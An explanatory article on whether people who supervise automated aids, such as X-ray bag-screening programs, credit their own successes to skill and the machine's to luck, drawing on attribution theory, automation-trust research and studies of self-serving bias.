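# Self-serving attribution bias in how people judge automated systems

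## Supervising a machine and explaining how it did

Self-serving attribution bias towards automated systems is the hypothesis that people who oversee machines credit their own successes to skill and the machine's to luck, and excuse their own errors more readily than the machine's. The idea draws on attribution theory, a branch of social psychology that grew out of work in the late 1950s and studies how people explain what happens. It also draws on human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment, including when operators trust automation and when they ignore it. The evidence is mixed, and researchers have tested the part about the machine's successes least, so the hypothesis remains a conjecture.

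In a simple example, an airport security officer works beside a program that marks X-ray images of bags as "threat" or "clear". The officer and the program judge the same 100 bags separately, and a hand search of every bag then shows who was right. Each was right on 70 bags. The next day they disagree about a bag, and the officer has to decide whose answer to follow.

The officer is a *supervisor*, a person who monitors an automated system, can accept or override its actions, and judges its performance. The program is an *aid*, an automated system that gives advice or acts on a task the person could also do. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) focuses on the same pairing of one operator with automation, and its examples include bag screening and a pilot watching an autopilot. *Reliability* is the share of cases an agent gets right, here 70 per cent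 for both.

Even when the officer and the program have equal scores, the officer could do better by knowing which of the two to believe on each bag. Suppose each is right on 70 of 100 bags, and the officer is no more likely to misjudge a bag the program got wrong than any other. Then on average both are right on 49 bags, both are wrong on 9, and they disagree on the other 42. Since there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right whenever they disagree, and each is right on 21 of those bags. An officer who never changes an answer, always defers to the program, or tosses a coin when they disagree will get 70 right on average. An officer who always knew which of the two to believe would get 91, but the two totals don't provide that information.

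### Trust and reliance

*Trust*, in this setting, is the expectation that the aid will perform well on an uncertain task, and *self-confidence* is the same expectation about oneself. In *Trust in automation*, a review that much later work builds on, Lee and See define trust as an attitude and tie it to situations in which a person is uncertain and vulnerable. Kohn and colleagues add that without uncertainty or risk, people don't need trust because they have certainty and control instead. If staff still searched every bag by hand before it reached the aircraft, the officer would hardly need to trust the program.

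*Relative trust* is trust in the aid minus self-confidence. (At one point in *Adaptive Support for Human-Computer Teams*, van Maanen (2010) instead subtracts trust in the aid's performance from trust in one's own.) Relative trust depends on perceived reliability, which is a person's estimate and may be wrong. Suppose the officer and the program each get 70 bags in 100 right, but she believes that she gets 80 right and the program 60. Each estimate is off by only ten points, but because the errors are in opposite directions, she sees a twenty-point gap where there is none.

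*Calibration* is the match between perceived and actual reliability. Lee and See describe it as a match between trust and what the automation can do, and they call the mismatches overtrust and distrust. They also ask how specific trust is, meaning whether it follows the capabilities of particular functions of a system and whether it changes with the situation. An officer who rates the program at exactly 70 per cent is perfectly calibrated overall but will still finish with 70 right. To get nearer to 91, she needs to trust the program more on some sorts of bag than on others.

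*Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the aid's output instead of one's own judgement. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic system and still not engage it because there is too little time or the effort outweighs the benefit. For the same reason, seeing a person accept advice in an experiment is not the same as observing trust, which, as Kohn and colleagues point out, nobody can observe directly.

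Parasuraman and Riley (1997) are the source of the usual names for the two ways reliance can go wrong. *Misuse* is relying on an aid when one should not, and *disuse* is failing to rely on it when one should. They name false alarms as a common reason for disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the same two terms for AI, which they treat as a more sophisticated form of automation.

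A bad outcome does not by itself prove either. If the officer follows the program on a bag and it is wrong, she has not necessarily misused it. With 70 against 70 and nothing else to go on, both choices were reasonable. It would be misuse to keep following the program on a type of bag where its record is poor.

### What a score leaves out

Part of the problem is sampling error. If an agent gets 70 of 100 items right, the usual 95 per cent interval for its long-run reliability is about 60 to 78 per cent. Two agents that tie on one batch may therefore differ considerably in long-run reliability.

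Testing more bags would shrink that interval, but two programs could still get the same score in different ways. Suppose one screening program recognises everything except ceramic blades, and 30 of the 100 bags contain one. Another recognises 40 of the bags and guesses at random on the other 60, getting 30 of those right on average. Both score 70. When the same images are run again, the first program will miss the same 30 bags, while the second will correct about 15 of its 30 errors and make about 15 new ones. The officer can work around the first program by checking for ceramic blades herself, but the second program's errors are random, so she can't learn what to look for from the bags it missed.

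The supervisor can see the score but has to infer what caused it. Lee and See include this kind of inference in their account of trust. People may base trust on an automated system's performance (its record), its process (how its algorithms work) or its purpose (why somebody built it). An operator can watch the performance but often has to infer the process from it. Such an inference is an *attribution*, a person's explanation of what caused an outcome.

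### Heider: inside or outside

The psychologist Fritz Heider wrote in *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958) that, in everyday thinking, the result of an action depends on "factors within the person and factors within the environment". If a luggage-screening program misses a knife, the cause may lie inside the program (it never learned to recognise that shape) or outside it (somebody packed the knife behind a laptop).

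Heider came to attribution from the theory of perception. *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology*, by Reisenzein and Rudolph, recounts that his early work dealt with how we see a stone when only light reaches the eye. He argued that we infer relatively constant objects from variable signs. He later explained the perception of other people in the same way, with behaviour as the variable sign from which we infer a person's lasting beliefs, desires and sentiments. An officer who concludes from a run of hits and misses that the program is "good with metal, bad with plastics" is reasoning in much the same way.

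According to Reisenzein and Rudolph, the psychologist Bertram Malle argues that later researchers misread Heider's book, and that Heider cared more about the distinction between intentional actions and everything else than about whether causes lie inside or outside a person. This objection matters a great deal for explaining why someone told a lie or gave to charity, but it matters less here, because an officer who misses a knife did not intend to miss it, and the question of intent hardly arises when a machine mislabels an X-ray image.

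### Kelley: comparing cases

Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people tell inside causes from outside ones somewhat as experimenters do, by checking what the outcome varies with. They use three kinds of information. *Consensus* is whether other people respond to the same thing in the same way. *Distinctiveness* is whether the person responds this way only to this thing. *Consistency* is whether the person responds the same way when the thing comes up again.

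Suppose the aid clears a bag that contains a knife. If other screeners catch the knife (low consensus), and the aid also misses knives in many other bags (low distinctiveness) and misses this one every time the image goes through (high consistency), the natural explanation is the aid. If everyone misses this knife, and the aid rarely misses any other but misses this one every time, the pattern points to the bag. If the aid usually catches this knife and missed it only this morning, consistency is low, and the cause is probably some temporary circumstance.

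There is also a mixed pattern, perhaps the most useful one for a supervisor, in which other screeners catch the knife and the program handles nearly all other bags but fails on this one every time. The problem is then the combination of this program and this kind of bag, as with the ceramic blades.

In *The How and What of Why*, McArthur (1972) tested whether people reason this way. She gave Yale undergraduates 16 short reports about other people, such as "John laughs at the comedian" or "George translates the sentence incorrectly". For 64 of the students, each report came with information indicating high or low consensus, distinctiveness and consistency, in all eight combinations. Another 23 students read the reports without this information. When consensus and distinctiveness were low and consistency was high, 86 per cent of explanations cited the person, compared with 24 per cent when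 students had no added information. When all three were high, 61 per cent cited the thing the person was responding to, compared with 18 per cent. When consistency was low, students cited circumstances more often, much as Kelley's rule implies.

But the students did not give the three kinds of information equal weight. Distinctiveness accounted for about 22 per cent of the variance in explanations that named the person, consistency for about 16, and consensus, or what other people did, for only 6. When the students had no information, they tended to name the person as the cause even for ordinary events. For four such events, including George's bad translation, they gave 35 explanations that named the person and 3 that named the dog, the sentence, the dancing partner or the bumper sticker involved. McArthur could find no logical reason for this and called it a bias.

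She acknowledges limits of her method that matter for supervisors. The students explained only other people's behaviour, so the results may not apply to someone who must also explain their own. They were also given the relevant information, so it is unclear whether people would look for it themselves. The officer in the bag case has little of this information. She knows how often the program fails on other bags, but each bag normally passes only once, so she has no direct evidence of consistency. Her only evidence of consensus may be her own answer.

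### Weiner: will it happen again?

The psychologist Bernard Weiner added the part of the theory that matters most for deciding what to do next. *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (Weiner, 1985) sorts causes along three dimensions. *Locus* is Heider's distinction between causes inside and outside the agent. *Stability* is whether the cause lasts. *Controllability* is whether the agent could change it at will. In one of Weiner's examples, a person manages to row across a lake, either because the lake is narrow or because the wind helped. Both causes are outside the rower, but the lake's width is a better basis for predicting the next crossing, because the lake will still be narrow tomorrow and the wind may not return.

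An earlier version of the scheme, from 1971, had only the first two dimensions and used them to classify four causes. Ability is inside and lasting, effort is inside and temporary, task difficulty is outside and lasting, and luck is outside and temporary. Controllability was added later to separate effort from causes like fatigue and mood, which are also inside and temporary but which nobody can simply switch off. Weiner later criticized the four labels because ability can grow with learning, some people are always lazy, and some think of luck as a personal trait. He thought "aptitude", "temporary exertion", "objective task characteristics" and "chance" would have been clearer. The dimensions have held up better. Weiner reviews seven statistical studies of how ordinary people group causes, and each of the three dimensions appeared in most of them, although several did not clearly find all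 three.

According to Weiner's *expectancy principle*, people who attribute an outcome to a lasting cause expect it again with more certainty. If they attribute it to a temporary cause, their expectation may stay the same, or they may expect something different next time. Earlier theorists thought these changes depended on locus, whether the cause is inside or outside the person, because success in games of skill raises people's expectations more than success in games of chance. Weiner replied that skill is both internal and more lasting than luck, and that expectations rise more because skill lasts.

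The officer can use locus to assign blame, but she needs stability to decide whether to accept the program's answer on the bag in front of her. Suppose the program misses several bags because of a smudge on the scanner's window. The cause is outside the program, so one might say that the misses are not its fault, but the smudge will still be there for the next bag unless somebody cleans it. If she believes that a lasting defect caused the program's 30 errors, she should expect about 30 more in the next 100 similar bags. If she blames a loose cable that a technician has since fixed, she should expect fewer. Similarly, she should be less confident that the 70 successes will continue if she regards them as luck. Two supervisors with identical records could thus arrive at different estimates of reliability.

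Weiner lists a dozen experiments that fit the principle. He admits that none is decisive alone, because other readings of the data remain possible, but he finds their agreement compelling. Findings from outside the laboratory are more varied. In one, consumers who thought a product had failed for a lasting reason, such as a bad company, expected more trouble and wanted their money back, whereas those who blamed a bad shipment were content with an exchange. In a later review, *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, Weiner goes further and calls the findings on causes and expectations definitively replicable. That is a strong claim, since in some classroom data students' expectations followed locus and controllability more closely than stability.

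### Ability, effort and luck in a machine

Weiner had people in mind, and his four causes fit a machine unevenly.

| Cause | In the officer | In the program |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Training and a practised eye | What it learned from its training data, or the rules its designers wrote |
| Effort | Attention to this bag | No close match; the nearest is the computation spent on the image |
| Task difficulty | A cluttered bag | A cluttered bag, or one unlike the training images |
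| Luck | A guess that came off | Sensor noise, or a random draw among possible answers |

Ability is the easiest cause to apply to a machine. If the training images contained no ceramic blades, the program will keep missing them until somebody retrains it. Rule-based aids have similar limits. Van Maanen notes that decision aids often work from incomplete or unreliable data and from simplifying assumptions, which make them brittle. These causes are internal to the aid and lasting, and the developer can control them but the aid can't.

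Success on an easy bag is weak evidence of ability for either an officer or a program, but task difficulty needs more care because what is easy for a person may be hard for a program, and the reverse. An officer who judges difficulty by how hard a bag seems to her may take the program's error on an "easy" bag for general incompetence when the fault is narrow. Weiner discusses a possible fourth dimension, *globality*, which is whether a cause affects many situations or only one. He left it out because no study had recovered it from people's judgements, but it seems hard to do without when judging machines. A program with no random element gives the same answer to the same image every time, so an error on that image is fully stable, but the supervisor still does not know how many other bags the same fault affects.

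Effort is the explanation that fits machines least well. Many current AI models can use more or less computation on a question, but a user or developer usually sets the limit, and a program does not get bored towards the end of a shift. So some excuses that are valid for a person do not apply to a machine. When the officer says that she missed a bag because she was tired, and that the program missed one because it cannot recognise the object, she may be right about both. Explaining the two errors differently is a bias only if the explanations differ more than the evidence supports.

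Luck affects how machines perform, but it is hard to classify. Electrical noise in the scanner is temporary, but whether it is external to the aid depends on whether the scanner counts as part of the aid. Some AI systems, including language models, choose their output partly by a random draw, so the same question can get a right answer one minute and a wrong one the next. The draw happens inside the system, which makes it closer to a person's passing mood than to luck in Weiner's sense. The odds behind the draw are lasting, however. If a system answers a certain question correctly seven times in ten, that rate reflects its ability, even though any single answer is partly luck.

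The officer can put the same image through the program twenty times and count the misses, which gives her the consistency information that Kelley's rule requires. She can't test herself this way, because by the second showing she remembers the bag.

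## Self-serving bias and its two explanations

The officer cannot rerun her own mistakes, so she has some freedom in how she explains them. *Self-serving bias* is the tendency to attribute one's successes to internal causes and one's failures to external ones more than the evidence warrants. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008), a review of the subject, gives the example of drivers who blame their accidents on the weather, the car or other drivers, but credit a narrow escape to their own alertness and skill.

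The bias has a self-enhancing part, taking too much credit for success, and a self-protecting part, accepting too little blame for failure. A person can show one without the other. An officer who treats every knife she finds as proof of her skill, but accepts blame for the ones she misses, shows only the first.

Researchers often merge the halves into a single score. In one recent experiment with AI advice, *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students rated from 1 to 7 how far their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task had caused each result. The average of the first two ratings is the internal score (INT), and the average of the last two is the external score (EXT). The bias index is then

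½ × [(INT − EXT after correct answers) + (EXT − INT after wrong answers)].

A student who only claims credit can get the same index as one who only shifts blame. For example, the index is 1.5 for a student with an INT of 6 and an EXT of 3 after correct answers, and 4 on both after wrong ones. It is also 1.5 for a student with 4 on both after correct answers, and an INT of 3 and an EXT of 6 after wrong ones. A high index also doesn't prove bias, because the index rises even when a student correctly blames the AI's bad advice for wrong answers.

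### Random success and failure

The standard experiment avoids part of this problem by assigning success at random. People take a test on which they can't easily judge their own performance. The experimenter tells a randomly chosen half that they did well and the other half that they did badly, regardless of their actual scores, and then asks everyone to rate ability, effort, task difficulty and luck as causes. Because the split is random, the two groups are equally able on average. If the first group cites ability and the second cites luck, a difference in ability can't explain their answers.

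But the participants don't know that the feedback is fake. They interpret it in light of what they already believed about themselves, and most college students have good reason to expect to do well on a test. An asymmetry in their answers may therefore reflect a sensible inference from misleading feedback.

In a 1975 review that started a long dispute, the social psychologists Miller and Ross found some support for the self-enhancing half of the bias and very little for the self-protecting half. They argued that even the self-enhancing half might not come from a wish to feel good. Later experiments found both halves in most designs, so their doubt about the self-protecting half has not held up well. Whether the bias comes from a wish to feel good has been harder to settle.

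### Motive or inference

On the motivational account, people explain results in their own favour because doing so protects or raises their self-esteem, so the bias should grow when more self-esteem is at stake. Shepperd and colleagues cite a 1976 experiment in which participants gave more self-serving explanations when they believed a test was well validated than when they believed it was new and unproven. This result is hard to explain on a purely cognitive account. A valid test is better evidence of ability, so someone reasoning only from the evidence should be more willing to blame a failure on low ability.

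A second motive is self-presentation, the wish to look good to other people. An audience can shrink the bias as well as enlarge it, because boasting can make a person look worse. In one experiment that Shepperd and colleagues describe, people claimed more credit for a group's success when they thought their claims were private than when they expected the whole group to see them. Socially anxious people took more blame for failure and less credit for success, particularly when they expected a retest or expected experts to evaluate them immediately. So the bias can't come only from a wish to impress others, and people may show less of it when they expect their claims to be checked.

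The cognitive account explains the bias by people's expectations. Forsyth and Schlenker (1977), in *Attributing the causes of group performance*, trace this account to the psychologist Daryl Bem, who proposed in 1972 that people who expect to succeed should attribute success to internal causes and failure to external ones, and that people who expect to fail should do the reverse. Miller and Ross added that most people, especially college students, have a long history of success.

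This pattern can arise without any wish to feel good. Suppose the officer believes that four in five of her trainer's reports reflect her real performance, and that the fifth is a mix-up, as likely to be good as bad. She expects to do well 90 per cent of the time. When she gets a good report, she should put the chance that it reflects her performance at 88 per cent. For a bad report, she should put it at only 44 per cent, because she expects to do badly so rarely that mix-ups would make up a large share of the bad reports. If she expected to do well only 10 per cent of the time, the two figures would be reversed. If she expected to do well half the time, both would be 80 per cent. Whether she is biased depends on whether she actually does well 90 per cent of the time.

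Intentions contribute to the same bias. People act in order to succeed, so only a success matches what they were trying to do. They also tend to look for a cause only when a result surprises them. Someone who expected to succeed because of her ability is unlikely to start by doubting that ability when she fails.

The best evidence for this account comes from varying what people expect. Several early studies found that men were more self-serving than women, but they used tasks, such as darts, at which men probably expected to do better. When researchers chose tasks at which women expected to excel and men expected to do poorly, women showed the bias more. Shepperd and colleagues report that people with negative expectations show less of the bias and sometimes reverse it. A need to protect self-esteem does not obviously explain a reversal, since people who expect to fail presumably still want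 to feel competent.

The two accounts are hard to distinguish. In *Self-Threat Magnifies the Self-Serving Bias*, Campbell and Sedikides (1999) pooled experiments on 14 factors thought to affect the size of the bias, including task importance, self-esteem, status and expectations. They classed one level of each factor as more threatening to a person's view of themselves, and found a larger bias at that level. This supports the motivational account, but a larger bias among people who expect to do well fits either account, because those people also have more to lose by failing. A cleaner test would hold expectations fixed while changing the stakes.

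Shepperd and colleagues think the choice between a cognitive and a motivational explanation is a false one. They draw on the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's argument that people ask "Can I believe this?" of a welcome conclusion and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one. The officer needs only adequate evidence to conclude that she is skilled after a success, but wants overwhelming evidence to conclude that she isn't after a failure. Weighing evidence is a cognitive process, but Shepperd and colleagues can think of no reason other than motive for using two standards. Motive also has limits, because people can't believe whatever they like about themselves without some evidence. This account seems to describe the bias correctly, although including both processes also makes it harder to refute.

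### How large the bias is

*Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) is the largest summary of the evidence, combining 503 effect sizes from 266 studies. On average, explanations of good and bad events differed by 0.96 standard deviations (*d* = 0.96). If both sets of ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen rating of a good event would be more self-crediting than a randomly chosen rating of a bad event about three times in four, compared with half the time if there were no asymmetry.

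| Sample | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| All samples | 0.96 |
| United States | 1.05 |
| Western | 0.70 |
| Asian | 0.30 |
| General community | 1.08 |
| Without psychopathology | 1.28 |
| With psychopathology | 0.48 |
| Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder | 0.55 |
| Anxiety | 0.46 |
| Depression | 0.21 |

The asymmetry appeared in nearly all samples and was largest in children and older adults. Mezulis and colleagues define the bias as attributing good events to more internal, stable and global causes than bad events, so people see their successes as more lasting as well as more their own. Weiner's expectancy principle implies that they should also be more confident of repeating those successes.

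These figures provide little evidence for one account over the other. Depressed people tend to have lower self-esteem and lower expectations, so both accounts predict that they will show a small bias. The cultural difference seems to fit the motivational account better, since personal success is less closely tied to self-worth in Eastern cultures, as Shepperd and colleagues point out. Some of the asymmetry in how people explain their successes and failures may also be justified.

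The claim about machines depends on the role of luck. In *Self‐Serving Attributions For Performance In Naturalistic Settings*, Mullen and Riordan combined 91 tests of the bias outside the laboratory. The bias was moderate for explanations by ability, but small for those by effort, task difficulty and luck. People were more likely to credit their success to skill than to blame their failure on bad luck.

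### Hidden causes and learning

If people can blame a result on something outside themselves, they may also learn less from it. Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes*, worked out how much less a rational person should learn, and tested the answer in two experiments with 80 and 255 participants. In a follow-up, *Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning*, Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues had people do a version of the same task in a brain scanner. In the task, players imagine they are mining for gold in the Wild West and choose between two mines on each turn. One mine yields gold 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and the rest of the time they yield rocks. In some territories a bandit sometimes swaps the gold for rocks, and in others a tycoon sometimes leaves extra gold. Players know that this happens on 30 per cent of turns,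 but not on which ones.

After each turn, the model revises the player's estimate of the chosen mine as follows:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate) × ψ

Here gold can count as 1 and rocks as 0, and ψ (psi) is the probability that the result came from the mine and not from the intruder. We can calculate ψ with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

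Suppose a player expects a mine in bandit territory to yield gold 70 per cent of the time. Gold can only have come from the mine, so ψ is 1. Rocks could have come from the mine on a turn when the bandit stayed away (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21) or from the bandit (0.3), so ψ is 0.21 divided by 0.51, or about 0.41. With a learning rate of 0.2, gold raises the estimate from 0.70 to 0.76. Rocks would lower it to 0.56 if there were no bandit, but they lower it only to 0.64 when the bandit could have left them. In tycoon territory, gold has the reduced effect instead.

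The players behaved much like this. They learned less from losses where the bandit was at work and less from gains where the tycoon was. The same people could therefore look optimistic or pessimistic depending on what they believed about hidden causes, and neither pattern required a wish to feel good. The calculation also has the same structure as the officer's reasoning about her trainer's reports. ψ after rocks is 0.62 for a mine that the player rates at only 30 per cent, so the more a player expects of a mine, the more readily she blames the bandit for a bad result.

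In the scanner study, which had 31 participants, Dorfman and colleagues compared versions of the model. The version that fit best used each player's own average guess about how often the intruder had acted, rather than the true rate of 30 per cent. So a person can apply the right rule and still learn the wrong amount from feedback, because they overestimate how often somebody interferes.

Blaming an outside cause for a result is also a separate step from discounting that result. *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning* compared age groups on a hidden-agent task. Children blamed the agents more often than adolescents and adults did, but they seem to have used those explanations less when they learned.

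### From explaining a result to believing in oneself

In *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave participants a test of skill, a touchscreen version of whack-a-mole with 800 milliseconds to hit each mole. For some stretches the feedback depended on how close to the centre the player had hit, and for others it was random. The rule switched without warning, and after each hit the player had to say which rule was in force.

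The 51 players in the main analysis answered "skill" significantly more often after good feedback than after bad. A little of this difference was justified, since good feedback came on 56 per cent of turns under the skill rule and 50 per cent under the random one. If the two rules were equally common, that alone would make "skill" 53 per cent likely after good feedback and 47 per cent after bad. The habit reduced the players' accuracy under the skill rule, where they were right less often after bad feedback because they tended to mistake their own poor aim for chance.

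Okamoto and colleagues then fitted a model to find the source of the error. Players may overrate their aim. A player who thinks the target zone is wider than it is will count a sloppy hit as a good one, and when bad feedback follows, she will conclude that the game is random. Or she may judge her hit correctly but give good feedback more weight than bad. The model showed both biases. Players were also overconfident when they blamed randomness. An inflated self-image can thus produce self-serving explanations before a player starts making excuses, although the experiment doesn't show where that self-image comes from.

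In *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs*, Mayer, Schröder and colleagues (2026) also studied how these attributions affect people's beliefs about their own ability. They asked 64 German students to estimate quantities such as the heights of houses and the weights of animals, then showed them scores unrelated to their answers. In two of the four categories, they told the students that the computer might have raised or lowered the score, and asked after each score whether the students thought it had. The students said yes more often when scores were worse than expected than when they were better, by about five percentage points after adjusting for how extreme the scores were. When they thought the computer had changed a score, they revised their beliefs about their ability about half as much as when they did not.

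This bias did not give the students a flattering view of themselves overall. They learned faster from bad surprises than from good ones, with median learning rates of 0.24 and 0.11. Even at half weight (0.12), a bad score that a typical student blamed on the computer moved her self-belief about as much as a good score she credited to herself.

The self-serving pattern was stronger in students with higher self-esteem. Depressive symptoms made no significant difference, but few of the students are likely to have been clinically depressed. Mayer and colleagues caution that the sample was small and that the study can't show whether self-esteem produces the explanations or the reverse. Each could plausibly influence the other. Zamfir and Dayan (2022), in *Interactions between attributions and beliefs at trial-by-trial level*, tracked online players through a difficult game of skill and found that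 beliefs about skill and explanations of results affected each other. An officer who starts out overconfident could stay that way for some time, because her confidence leads her to make excuses that preserve it.

### When the other party is a machine

The computer in Mayer's experiment was a possible source of sabotage. An aid that does the officer's own job can also outperform or correct her, which leaves her with the aid's performance to explain as well as her own. The definition of self-serving bias covers only her explanation of her own performance. A blog post about the experiment, *When success doesn't stick*, describes two co-authors playing a football video game against each other. Each blamed their own mistakes on the controller, the connection or an imaginary secret "devil robot", and often credited the other's goals to an imaginary "angel robot". The post leaves open whether explaining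 away an opponent's success is a separate strategy. This is only an anecdote, but it is very close to what the hypothesis about machines requires.

On the motivational account, the answer depends on whether being outperformed by the machine hurts a person's pride. Few people mind that a calculator is better at arithmetic, but an officer who prides herself on spotting knives may well mind when a program finds one she missed. She could protect her pride by calling its success a fluke or the bag an easy one. The more she values the skill, the stronger this tendency should be. Being corrected in front of colleagues threatens her pride further, but it may also make her more careful about excuses, since the program's record could show that they are false.

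On the cognitive account, the officer's pride matters only if it affects what she expects. If she expects the program to do badly, she will see its successes as luck and its errors as typical. If she expects it to do well, she should credit its successes to ability and look for outside causes when it fails, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The two accounts therefore predict different reactions to a machine with an excellent reputation. On the motivational account, people should be more eager to explain away its successes because it is a more threatening rival, while on the cognitive account they should be less inclined to because they expect it to succeed.

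Self-serving bias may also depend on whether people see a machine as a rival. The Decision Lab's *Why do we blame external factors for our own mistakes?* summarises a 2024 experiment by Coutts, Gerhards and Murad. People read feedback in their own favour when it mixed their ability with a teammate's, but they revised their beliefs without bias when a random factor replaced the teammate. An officer may therefore show the bias if he or she thinks of the program as a colleague with abilities of its own, but not if he or she thinks of it as a noisy instrument. Researchers have begun to test self-threat directly in teams that pair people with AI.

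## Skill for the supervisor, luck for the machine: what the claim says

The claim predicts a typical explanation for each of four cases: the supervisor's success, the supervisor's failure, the machine's success and the machine's failure.

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Skill: "I know a knife when I see one." | A passing or outside cause: "The bag was crammed and I was tired." |
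| Machine | Luck or an easy case: "Anyone would have caught that one." | A lasting defect: "It can't cope with crammed bags." |

Classic self-serving bias covers only how supervisors explain their own results. Allen, Robson and colleagues, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of self-serving attribution biases in the competitive context*, combined 69 studies of 10,515 athletes and found that they tended to credit themselves for success and blame outside factors for failure. These findings don't show how the same athletes would explain an opponent's results, let alone a machine's.

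The claim also requires a contrast between the two rows. *Self-machine asymmetry* means explaining a machine's outcomes differently from one's own outcomes of the same kind. If an officer credits her own hits to skill and blames her misses on bad luck, and explains the program's hits and misses the same way, she has a self-serving pattern but no self-machine asymmetry. The claim is true of her only if she explains the program's results less favourably than her own on similar bags and the evidence doesn't justify the difference.

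The claim covers slightly more of the supervisor's excuses for failure than the textbook bias does. Tiredness is an internal cause, so strictly speaking, an officer who blames it isn't being self-serving. But by Weiner's expectancy principle, a temporary excuse like tiredness protects her self-confidence better than a lasting external one, such as a steady supply of crammed bags.

The meaning of luck is less obvious for the machine. A program with no random element can't make a lucky guess the way a person can, but it can be right for a bad reason. Suppose it raises an alarm because of a heavy belt buckle, and a knife happens to lie underneath. The alarm counts as a success, although the buckle alone would have set it off. An officer who calls this lucky is correct, and she could prove it by scanning the buckle without the knife. The claim is that supervisors call the machine lucky when they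 have no such proof.

### Luck as an explanation for other people's success

The luck explanation comes from research on how people judge members of different groups. In 1974 the social psychologist Kay Deaux and her student Tim Emswiller asked people to explain equally good performances by a man and a woman. When the task had masculine associations, people gave the man relatively more credit for ability and thought the woman luckier. They showed no such difference for the feminine task, which they thought was easier, though they had no good reason to. Deaux (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls that she had predicted the result, reasoning that people who expect a man to do better will explain his success and a woman's differently.

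A study from India, included in *Ability or luck* (Hamilton and Lordan, 2023), a review of 16 papers on how people explain others' success, shows the role of expectations more clearly. Students thought successful people luckier when their gender did not fit the stereotype for their job. They gave a successful female bank manager an average luck rating of 3.41, compared with 2.48 for a male one. For successful personal assistants, the average was 3.10 for the man and 2.26 for the woman.

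The gender effect has not proved robust. Few of the gender studies in Hamilton and Lordan's review found that people attributed women's success to luck more than men's, and in one, female managers tended to see men as luckier. In the meta-analysis *He's skilled, she's lucky* (1996), Swim and Sanna traced most of the differences they found to how researchers had measured explanations. For example, if a participant has to divide a circle among ability, effort, task difficulty and luck, a bigger slice for ability leaves less for luck, even if she has no opinion about luck. Experiments on machines can avoid this problem by asking participants to rate each cause separately.

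Race made a more consistent difference. In one study that Hamilton and Lordan review, white managers attributed a white manager's success mainly to ability and effort, and a black manager's to luck and an easy job. In a larger study of supervisors and the managers under them, differences by race shrank as they got to know each other better. If the same holds for machines, a supervisor should become less inclined to attribute a program's results to luck after months of working with it.

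In 1979, Thomas Pettigrew had named the general pattern the "ultimate attribution error". On his account, prejudiced people see bad behaviour by members of an out-group (a group they don't belong to) as a sign of what those people are like, and explain good behaviour away. He said they can do this by calling the person an exception, citing luck or a special advantage, crediting unusual effort, or pointing to the circumstances. Miles Hewstone's 1990 review of later studies found that people often explained away an out-group's success and blamed its failures on low ability, though by no means in every study. Brown, Houghton and colleagues (2014), in *The attribution of success when using navigation aids*, drew on Hewstone's work to study how people explain finding their way or getting lost.

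Most of Pettigrew's options also apply to a machine. An officer could say that the program is good only at pistols, or that it had an unfair advantage because its training set contained that image. She might also deny that it contributed anything. Heilman and Haynes (2005) point out that when people produce something together, observers can only infer what each person did, so they can easily assume that somebody else did the important part. A study that asked only about luck would miss all of these responses, and might wrongly conclude that the officer gave the machine full credit.

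### Is a machine an out-group?

The research on groups is relevant only if people treat a machine somewhat as they treat an outsider. Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues tested this with 500 online participants in *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*. Each participant saw a cluster of dots too briefly to count, guessed whether there were more or fewer than a given number, and then shared out resources depending on whether another agent had made the same guess. Some believed the agent was a person, and others believed it was an AI. Zhuang and colleagues had predicted more discrimination against the AI, but participants favoured agents who agreed with them about equally in both cases. On a scale from −12 to 12, the estimated difference was 0.05 (interval −0.52 to 0.61).

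People can care more about whether a player is on their team than whether it is human. In *Our Robots, Our Team*, Fraune (2020) put 81 students on teams of two people and two robots that competed at guessing prices. The winners then decided how loud a blast of noise each player would hear. Participants favoured their own team's robots over the other team's humans, although they favoured humans over robots overall. In the four experiments of *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams*, people likewise felt more empathy for teammates and took more pleasure in opponents' misfortunes, and the strength of this bias did not depend on whether the other player was a robot.

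These experiments measured generosity, noise and feelings. None asked participants to explain a machine's success, so it is still a guess that people who treat machines as an out-group also explain machines' successes as they would an out-group's. If that guess is right, it counts against the claim in many workplaces, because an aid on the officer's own team would be an insider, and people tend to extend their self-serving explanations to insiders.

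Disagreement may matter more than group membership. In Zhuang's experiment, people penalised an agent for giving a different answer, yet an aid's answer is useful to a supervisor mainly when it differs from hers. If the officer and the program disagree and the program turns out to be right, it has succeeded by doing what she thought was wrong. In an experiment that The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes, participants read about a university president who let a controversial speaker give a talk, with good results. Participants who disagreed with the decision called the good outcome lucky, while those who thought it morally right did not.

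An officer who calls the program lucky may only mean that she still thinks its answer was unlikely to be right. Researchers could test this by having a colleague overrule her as often as the program does and be right just as often. If she calls the colleague equally lucky, she isn't calling the program lucky because it is a machine.

### Telling the claim apart from similar biases

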